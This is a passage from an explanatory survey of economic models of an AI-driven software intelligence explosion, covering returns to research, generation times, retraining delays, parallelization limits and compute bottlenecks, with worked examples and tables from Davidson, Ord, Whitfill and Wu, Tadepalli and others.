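| Initial value of r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible efficiency gain before a ceiling | 10^6 | 10^11 | 10^16 |
| Elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to AI labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

At least three years of progress fitted into one year in about 60% of the runs, and at least ten years did in about 20%. At least three years fitted into four months in about 40% of the runs, and at least ten years did in about 10%. A "year of progress" means a recent year's gains from both chips and software. Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributed half, so three years of progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software improvements.

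Much of the compression comes from the immediate speed-up rather than the feedback loop. If software progress became eight times faster and stayed at that speed, one year would produce eight years of software improvements, or four years of progress by the paper's measure. That passes the three-year mark without any further acceleration. Reaching ten years would take either a steady twentyfold speed-up or a strongly accelerating loop, so it happens much less often in the simulations.

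The ceiling limits how long the acceleration lasts. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after one-sixth of the doublings, which is about a 70-fold improvement in efficiency with the median ceiling. Progress then continues but slows. If r starts at 3.6, the acceleration lasts for 72% of the doublings.

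They estimate the ceiling in two stages. First, they suppose that a human lifetime of learning is between 100 and 1 million times more efficient than training the first AI able to do all the research. They then guess that the best possible methods are another 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient than human learning. They call these estimates especially speculative, and one critic objected that the presentation looks more rigorous than such inputs justify.

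### Whether returns stay constant

The standard model keeps r constant no matter how far efficiency rises. Forethought defends this as an approximation because, in many industries, each doubling of cumulative production has lowered costs by a similar percentage. For transistors and solar panels, this pattern has lasted for decades. The evidence is indirect, since it concerns production more than research. Eth and Davidson also accept that r must eventually fall to zero, because research cannot get past physical limits, but they see no reason to expect those limits to be just above human ability.

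A falling r would make an explosion temporary. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes such a case using a number that plays the same role as r. This number is the boost that each gain in capability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Gains build on one another while the number is above 1. In one version, capability x runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, and the rate at which research gets harder is 2/(1 − x).

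If the boost stays at 6, the ratio starts at 3 and falls to 1.5 halfway to the limit, 1 at two-thirds of the way, and 0.6 at four-fifths. A major scientific advance could move the limit further away and restart the process, so Burtsev does not treat the end of one acceleration as a final ceiling.

The value of r may also have fallen by the time AI takes over the research, because less capable AIs will already have made many of the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden reduced their median estimate from 1.7 to 1.2 for this reason, assuming that efficiency would keep improving until 2030.

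### Full automation and better researchers

If AI does all of the research, as in L = C·A, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to the supply of researchers. This increase is smaller while people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by multiplying r by the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% gain in efficiency. With r at 1, they calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research 15% more productive for progress to accelerate by itself.

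As a rough check, they used a report from Anthropic's staff of a fourfold gain in productivity from an AI system in 2026. Models had improved by about 16 points since early 2025, so the gain amounts to 9% per point. This would put the strength of the loop at about 0.6, below the threshold of 1. They think the fourfold figure is probably exaggerated, which would make the estimate lower, but they expect the loop to be getting stronger.

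The condition r > 1 can also fail after full automation if research needs computing power for experiments and extra AI labour cannot replace it. In that case, the version of the model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) produces an explosion only if ideas get easier to find, meaning β is negative. The model also leaves out the time needed to train each new system.

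Finally, the standard model assumes that enough weaker researchers can replace a better one, an assumption Tadepalli criticised with his example of first-year students. Forethought tries to account for better researchers by converting quality into quantity. It counts an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if the improvement adds as much research output as doubling the number of copies would.

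The result depends heavily on an uncertain conversion rate, which is the number of workforce doublings that would be as useful as the better AI made possible by one doubling of training efficiency. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2, which raised their estimate of r from 1.4 to 2.8 before any other adjustments.

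Tadepalli treats quality and quantity as interchangeable only within a single task, where a cheap, adequate AI can more plausibly substitute for an expensive, excellent one. His model counts the ability to do new tasks separately, so running more copies of an AI does not expand the range of tasks it can do.

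## How long each round of improvement takes

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), the American researcher Ray Solomonoff modelled what would happen once AI systems did much of the work of making computers cheaper. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a simpler version of the model. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the new computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The total is

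2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

and by then computing speed has doubled infinitely many times. Yudkowsky's reply to Kurzweil uses the same kind of sum, starting at 18 months.

Computing speed becomes infinite in a finite time only if the intervals between doublings shrink quickly enough. If the nth doubling takes 2/n years, the doublings last two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on. These intervals approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so computing speed stays finite on every date. If the nth doubling takes 2/n² years, the intervals add up to about 3.3 years, and computing speed becomes infinite at the end of that time.

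Solomonoff's own version has two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and let x be the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1.

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173·c

R is yearly spending on AI researchers divided by the initial cost of matching the whole human community. The constant 0.173 makes computing power per dollar double every four years, roughly the pace in 1985, if the community stays the same size. Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after about 4.5 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting spending to a hundredth therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

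Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop working before that point. He thought it very likely that the research community would grow a hundredfold within the 11 years. But the equations assume that better computers never get harder to invent, and that researchers can use them as soon as they are invented. Models based on Jones's equation correct the first assumption, but most keep the second.

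### Rounds of fixed length

Ord replaces the continuous equation with separate rounds. In each round, the current AI helps build a better one, which starts contributing to research only when the round ends. He calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The few late neutrons in Fermi's reactor greatly slowed its growth by lengthening its average generation time.

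If the generation time is fixed, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. A can therefore grow faster than exponentially but can't become infinite in finite time. In the table, each round lasts three months and adds A² to A. If the same gains fed back continuously, A would become infinite by the end of month 3.

| Month | A | Growth during the round | Average doubling time during the round |
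|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | |
| 3 | 2 | 2 times | 3 months |
| 6 | 6 | 3 times | 1.9 months |
| 9 | 42 | 7 times | 1.1 months |
| 12 | 1,806 | 43 times | 17 days |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 1,807 times | 8 days |

The doubling time approaches zero even though every round takes three months. A forecaster can recognise faster-than-exponential growth from doubling times alone, but needs the generation time, which is the length of each round, to tell whether growth could become infinite in a finite time.

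Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, get the same result from a version of Jones's equation in which the supply of AI researchers depends on the algorithms of a few months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the latest ones. Any fixed delay keeps the model from reaching infinity at a finite date, even if r is above 1. With Whitfill's λ and β, and growth that starts at one doubling every 4.5 months, the model reaches infinity after about 17 months without a delay. With a three-month delay it never does, but the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, A could go from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion in just over a year.

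### The condition for reaching infinity

Generation times can also shrink, as they do in Solomonoff's model. Ord's singularity theorem covers any loop made of separate rounds. If T_n is the length of the nth round and ΔA_n is the gain in that round, A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If the rounds don't shrink fast enough, their times add up to infinity and only finitely many rounds finish by any date, so A is still finite at that date, however large each gain is. A also never passes a certain level if the gains have a finite sum, even with infinitely many rounds.

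Ord illustrates this with two loops. Suppose that in both, A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year. In one loop, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A rises from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years from the start, it has 620 digits. But the total time the rounds take, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, has no finite sum, so A never reaches infinity.

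In the other loop, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. All the rounds together take about 100.6 years, but their gains add up to infinity, so A becomes infinite at the end of that time. After a million rounds and 13.5 years, A has risen only to about 15, and it passes 1,000 less than two days before the end. The loop that never reaches infinity is therefore a much greater concern for anyone planning for the next decade.

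### Why rising growth rates are not enough

On Ord's path dA/dt = A·log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A stays finite on every date. If A starts at 10, it takes as long to go from 10 to 100 as from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. Ord suggests that this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another. But a small amount of duplicated work, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, could easily end this pattern, which is a narrow special case among continuous equations. Once the length of each round matters, however, Ord considers growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite to be the default.

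If a measure's monthly growth rate started at 10% and rose by ten percentage points each month, the measure would be about 310 times its starting value after one year and 81 million times after two, but still finite. A hyperbolic curve can grow more slowly at first and still reach infinity. For example, one that starts at a growth rate of 10% a month could be growing at 12.5% after one month and 16.7% after two, and reach infinity after five months.

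Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth with a 5% risk of error. This observer sees every improvement and knows both the initial pace and how strong any acceleration would be. With Whitfill's values, the observer would need to see about eight or nine improvements if each doubled A, and roughly a tenth of the expected time to infinity would then remain. If each improvement raised A by only 1%, the observer would need to see about 130, but about 60% of the time would remain. Real observers know much less and have to consider more than two possible paths.

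### Loops from seconds to decades

AI can improve many parts of its own development, and a round of improvement takes far longer for some parts than for others. The durations in the table come from Ord, Forethought, and Chan and colleagues.

| What AI improves | Typical length of a round |
|---|---|
| The software around a model, such as its instructions and tools | seconds |
| Post-training, which refines a model's behaviour and skills | usually much shorter than pretraining, but getting longer |
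| Pretraining, in which a model acquires most of its abilities | about three months or more |
| Chips made in existing or new factories | years |
| A successor to the most advanced method of printing chips | decades |

Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements soonest. An agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions may get somewhat better, but he thinks it is very unlikely to improve without limit unless the model itself changes. Developers can run short loops inside long ones, for example by improving the same model repeatedly through post-training. Chan and colleagues consider this a possible way around long training runs, but they have no direct evidence on how far slow processes limit progress.

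### Retraining from scratch

Eth and Davidson think that the need to train each new generation of AI would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. If training takes two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient, developers could use a factor of 3 to cut training to about 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. As long as they keep doing this, each generation takes less time to train than the last.

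In a rough companion note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson estimates how much retraining would slow progress. Without retraining, he expects software to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, developers also have to halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so each doubling of the pace takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the fastest explosions the most. In an extreme case where one software doubling would have been enough to double the pace, developers would need two.

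Davidson's spreadsheet models give much longer delays. They assume that AI suddenly takes over all the research before developers have had time to shorten their training runs, making software progress about ten times faster than in 2025. The table shows how long the models take to reach infinity. The last row also starts from a faster pace of progress than the others.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
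|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

All these models reach infinity only because they put no lower limit on training time. In Davidson's simple estimate, training time halves once for every six doublings of software efficiency. Davidson and Houlden's median ceiling is a 100-billion-fold gain in efficiency, which allows about 36 doublings and therefore six halvings. A 90-day run would shrink to about a day and a half and get no shorter, though progress would be extremely fast by then.

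Shortening a training run this way also requires developers to spread the computation over enough chips at once. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if they can't.

### Limits to doing research in parallel

Jones's equation allows for duplicated work, since λ is usually below 1, but it puts no limit on how fast progress can go. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory can make progress 100 times as fast by hiring 10,000 times as many researchers. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI finds this implausible, and in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) he gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

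Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, limits the pace of research. If a laboratory can run ten million AI researchers but can coordinate only one million, the other nine million add nothing until coordination improves.

Some steps in AI research must happen in order, because many computations need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening a single experiment takes something like faster chips. Researchers also need to avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of an AI may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. But their similarity is also a weakness. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins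 might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

The outcome depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, the usual condition r > 1 still predicts an explosion. If it lags behind that supply but improves faster than the technology they are working on, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. So a historical r above 1 is not enough to predict an explosion, although in this model an r below 1 still rules one out if the stock of chips is fixed.

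Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and writes that researchers have barely studied how strong these limits are. He proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time to work on it. The team size at which extra agents mostly duplicated work would help locate the limit. The experiment would have to separate this effect from the problem getting harder as the agents made progress.

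### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could reduce generation times to almost nothing. If they have a lower limit and each round multiplies A by the same factor, he expects an explosion to pass through four phases:

1. Human researchers produce exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but at machine speed.
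4. A approaches some ceiling and levels off.

For example, suppose each round raises A by 50%, and the first rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If the rounds kept halving in length, A would reach infinity after two years. If no round can take less than a month, A is only about 7.6 times its starting value by then. After that it grows about 130-fold a year, compared with 1.5-fold in the first year, until it nears the ceiling. Ord's constant tenfold speed-up of research involves no such acceleration, but it could be dangerous too.

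Measurements from the second phase can't establish what will happen later, because the conditions in Ord's theorem concern every future round. Rounds that have become 10% shorter each time may soon reach their minimum length, and a loop with weak gains now may have stronger ones later. Ord treats an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and also wants to know how the elasticity has been changing and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training with verifiable rewards.

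## Bottlenecks: scarce computing power and tasks AI cannot do

Even if each round of improvement became very short, a shortage of something that extra AI labour cannot supply could slow AI research. Researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and they may still need people for tasks that AI cannot do. The effect of such a shortage depends on how well AI labour can substitute for whatever is scarce.

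### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Economists often describe both cases with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. Applied to AI research, it is

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where F is effective research effort, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, whether human or AI, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily a laboratory can swap one input for the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a laboratory that minimises its costs uses σ% more computing power per worker. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ·L^(1−γ), which economists call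 the Cobb–Douglas function.

Suppose K and L both start at 1 and γ is 0.5, so F is also 1. AI then raises L a hundredfold while the number of experiments stays fixed. With σ = 0.5,

F = 1/(0.5·1 + 0.5·0.01) = 1.98

and with σ = 2,

F = (0.5·√1 + 0.5·√100)² = 30.25

The table gives research effort for other values of σ and other increases in labour.

| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Ceiling |
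|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu replace the number of researchers in Jones's equation with this function. They assume AI can do all the research and the amount of computing power stays fixed. The condition for an explosion then depends on σ.

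| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ)·λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 when both inputs have equal weight. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

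### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and the companies used more of it per employee. The size of that response gives σ. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, a company with σ = 2 uses 100 times as much of it per employee, and one with σ = 0.5 uses only 3.2 times as much.

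They made this calculation in two ways. In the baseline version, the input is total computing power for research. In the other, it is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the laboratory's largest models. As those models grow, the same computing power allows fewer such experiments.

| Sample or method | σ, total computing power | σ, near-frontier experiments |
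|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The main estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but with a standard error of 0.18 the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing without more experiments, which practically rules out an explosion. The baseline estimate of 2.58 allows one, because it means that AI labour can replace computing power very well.

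The estimates differ because they use different prices for computing. Laboratories spent a shrinking share of their budgets on wages and a growing share on computing power. The price of computing power fell, and an input that gets cheaper takes a larger share of spending when it is a substitute for labour. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and an input that gets more expensive relative to labour takes a larger share when the two are complements.

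Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is right. If the baseline were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, but it did. The other version has worse data because they had no yearly figures for research computing power and assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much for research as for training. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, but the estimate depends on changes in that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the real ratio over time would.

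The table also contains an exception to their claim that alternative calculations gave qualitatively similar results. When they calculate computing prices differently, the baseline estimate of σ falls to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold. Its standard error is 0.10, so it is compatible with values on either side. Even a σ of 0.89 would leave plenty of room for growth, since with equal weights it implies that research effort could rise to at most about 300 times its current level.

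### Davidson's reply to the objection

Epoch AI had earlier based the objection on evidence from US manufacturing, where one estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.7. If the two inputs are weighted equally, that elasticity would limit AI research to about five times its current pace, however many AI researchers were added, and research would then slow as ideas got harder to find. Epoch AI concluded that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

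Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, a difference that could easily be missed in noisy data.

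The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much progress would speed up if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was a factor of six.

Estimates over longer periods tend to put σ closer to 1, possibly because companies find ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Reorganising a factory can take years, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop unpromising ones early. He finds it implausible that unlimited AI labour would hit a ceiling below ten times the current pace, and somewhat implausible that the ceiling would be below thirty times, so he expects σ between about 0.83 and 1. This range depends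 mainly on his own judgement, formed partly by talking to AI researchers, and no measurement confirms it.

Davidson also disputes that the number of experiments is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then grow together. In the function above, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, so an explosion would again depend only on whether r exceeds 1.

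This reply fails if researchers need near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms also make the largest models more capable, so an experiment must become more ambitious to stay near the frontier, and the number that fit on the chips does not change. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of computing power, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. That is good evidence against a strict limit, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because the number of researchers and the total supply of chips grew rapidly over the same decade.

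A reader challenged the bottleneck objection in a comment on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* The reader said that computing power for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by perhaps three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should by now be so scarce that extra chips would be almost useless, yet AI companies still want more of them. Davidson found this compelling as an argument against a low σ for total computing power, but weaker against the version of the objection that concerns near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments has changed much less.

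Davidson expects the bottleneck to matter mostly in the later stages of an explosion. If σ is 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research about tenfold, compared with 32-fold if σ is 1. A 100,000-fold increase speeds it up 20-fold, compared with 316-fold. He puts the chance of a large explosion despite the bottleneck at 10% to 40%, where "large" means that effective compute for training grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

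### Experiments that could measure the bottleneck

Scarce computing power can prevent an explosion even without putting a ceiling on research effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider the case where σ is exactly 1. In a competitive market, the share of a company's spending that goes to each input should then match that input's weight in the function. They guess that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on computing power, which makes its weight, γ, two-thirds. Extra AI labour then counts for only a third as much as in the standard model, so an explosion requires r to exceed 3 rather than 1. Equivalently, r can be divided by 3 and compared with 1. This lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and their other central estimates also fall below 1.

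Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical work on existing data would add little, and that researchers should run experiments. Laboratories could randomly assign different computing budgets to their researchers and compare how much progress each makes. They could also train models of several sizes with the same new algorithm to see whether gains in small training runs carry over to large ones. Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data, because they would consider an intelligence explosion less likely if data had produced most of the past gains. The main obstacle is cost, since testing an idea at the largest scale requires a training run of that size.

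Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper options. A laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour in the experiment instead of assigning human staff. It could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But managers' answers would have to be very precise to distinguish a gain of 33% from one of 46%.

### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

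Small experiments are more likely to be enough if new algorithms work equally well at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most valuable ones did not. They were trying to explain an earlier result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

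The researchers took a small modern language model, replaced individual components with older ones, and measured how much more computing power it needed to perform as well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. They also compared the model with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer, on which today's models are based. Together, all the changes they tested reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped. Even with published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better training data, the total saving at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

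The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computing power, from 7.9-fold in one comparison to 29-fold at a higher level of performance. Extrapolation puts it at about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and 352-fold for those of 2023. A better balance between model size and training data, which developers adopted in 2022, reduced the computing power needed at the 2023 scale by another factor of 3.7. All other changes combined reduced it by a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, the three savings come to about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The transformer and the better balance, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 10.4 of those doublings.

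*Algorithmic progress in language models* credited the transformer with about 20% of the gains, or nearly two years of progress, while Gundlach and colleagues credit it with 72%. They extrapolated from small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and small errors in the trend would change their estimate considerably. The estimate also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained and covers neither reinforcement learning nor anything developed after 2023.

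Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this pattern could mean for a laboratory that cannot get more chips. In their example, capability is

C = min(A, T)·T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. Suppose T stays at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. They don't claim that real AI is this limited.

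The results of Gundlach and colleagues count both for and against Davidson's hope of learning from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a new algorithm can look unimpressive in a small test, so a laboratory without enough chips might never discover its value. But they detected the transformer's growing advantage using very small models. AI systems doing research would need fewer large experiments if they could reliably recognise such trends, although the trend is easier to spot for someone who already knows that transformers succeeded.

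The measured rate of progress also depends on which older design researchers use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large "mixture of experts" models, which are transformers that use only part of their network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. An estimate of r based on the higher figure would be a poor guide to progress on a fixed set of chips.

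### Tasks that people still do

Most of the models described so far assume that AI has taken over all of the research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied partial automation in a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth. In their model, production requires many tasks that complement one another. As machines get better at some tasks, the others take up a growing share of the total cost and eventually determine how fast production can grow. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and according to Tadepalli, it is why Aghion and his co-authors emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

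For example, suppose a research project takes a team ten months, and AI can do nine months of the work instantly. The remaining month still takes a month, so the project goes ten times as fast at most. Tadepalli derives a more general limit for AI research with a fixed human staff. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even with unlimited AI labour, research effort cannot exceed

(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

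times what the staff could achieve alone. In this formula σ describes substitution between research tasks, such as whether better analysis can make up for a shortage of new ideas.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit with σ = 0 | Limit with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

The limit is finite as long as people do any of the tasks, but it rises as AI takes over more of them. Research can therefore keep accelerating without becoming fully automated if the share of tasks left to people shrinks quickly enough.

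### Capability and efficiency in Tadepalli's model

Tadepalli built a model to find out how quickly that share has to shrink. He calls the share of research tasks that AI can do its capability, and the output it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks its efficiency. When the level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ%. With λ and β as in Jones's equation, a software intelligence explosion requires both

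λη > β

and

λμ > (1−σ)·β

These conditions can also be written as two returns, each of which must exceed 1. The returns to efficiency are λη/β, and the returns to capability are λμ/((1−σ)·β). In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

If AI's efficiency improves quickly but its capability does not, the tasks left to people limit progress. In the opposite case, computing power limits progress, because AI has to spread its labour over more tasks on the same chips. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for AI to do the work of another 9,000. However many tasks AI can do, the laboratory's research effort cannot exceed that of 10,000 researchers until AI becomes more efficient.

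Tadepalli's estimate of r for running AI systems, 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52), gives the returns to efficiency. The returns to capability are harder to estimate, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Instead, he assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He uses 96 METR tasks with measured human completion times to estimate how research work is divided between short and long tasks.

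On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that was left. If people still do half of the work, their share falls to 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and about 3% after three. The calculation is

returns to capability = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/(0.39 × 0.86)

In the numerator, 1.31 measures how quickly the amount of work declines as tasks get longer. Time horizons were growing at a continuous rate of 1.93 a year, doubling every 131 days, and 0.46 is the share of that growth due to better software rather than more computing power. In the denominator, 0.39 is 1−σ and 0.86 is the continuous growth rate of research staff. The result, calculated from unrounded inputs, is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

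Both central estimates exceed 1, so the model predicts an explosion, but progress would no longer accelerate indefinitely if the returns to efficiency were about 6% lower. The 49% of simulations that produced an explosion met both conditions. Of all simulations, 37% failed only because efficiency improved too slowly, 7% failed only because capability improved too slowly, and the remaining 7% failed for both reasons.

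The estimate of 3.45 for the returns to capability is uncertain, and the median in the simulations is only 2.01. Nobody has measured σ for research tasks. Tadepalli borrowed the value of 0.61 from GATE and varied it between 0 and 0.83 in the simulations. If σ were 0, the returns to capability would fall to about 1.35. The figure of 1.31 comes from the 15 tasks in the sample that take people more than four hours. The longest takes 18.5 hours, whereas real research projects can last months. Fitting the same curve to all tasks over one hour gives 0.52 instead of 1.31. With that value and a σ of 0, the returns to capability would be only about 0.5.

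Using METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the central estimate to about 4.1, but this would make little difference to the outcome because efficiency was the tighter constraint, with the lower returns, in 80% of the simulations.

The returns to efficiency depend heavily on how much algorithms can improve without larger training runs. Tadepalli combines four growth rates, giving a weight of one-sixth to the part of Gundlach's estimate that does not depend on scale, which is only about 9% a year. Used alone, this rate would make the returns to efficiency about 0.1 and rule out an explosion. The low weight is reasonable because the rate measures only certain improvements to training, while Tadepalli's model depends on the cost of running AI.

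The model omits computing power for experiments, so the 49% does not reflect the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. If AI became much better than people at choosing what to research, the model would capture this only as a gain in efficiency on that task. Because people always keep some of the work in the model, Tadepalli considers it unsuitable for predicting what would happen after full automation, which some experts expect within a few years.

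### Growth spurts

AI will probably be better at improving some parts of its own development than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. In their example, training requires two processes whose computing costs add up, and AI can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency A then depends on the efficiencies of the two processes:

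1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Apart from a constant, this is the substitution function with σ = 0.5. If A₁ stays fixed, A can never exceed A₁, however large A₂ becomes.

Suppose AI can improve a process that initially uses 90 of the 100 units of computing power in a training run. AI makes the process 1.5 times as efficient in the first month, another 3 times in the second, then 6, 12 and 24 times in the next three months.

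| Month | Cost of the process AI improves | Cost of the other process | Overall efficiency | Growth during the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 1.0 | |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 1.4 | 43% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 3.3 | 133% |
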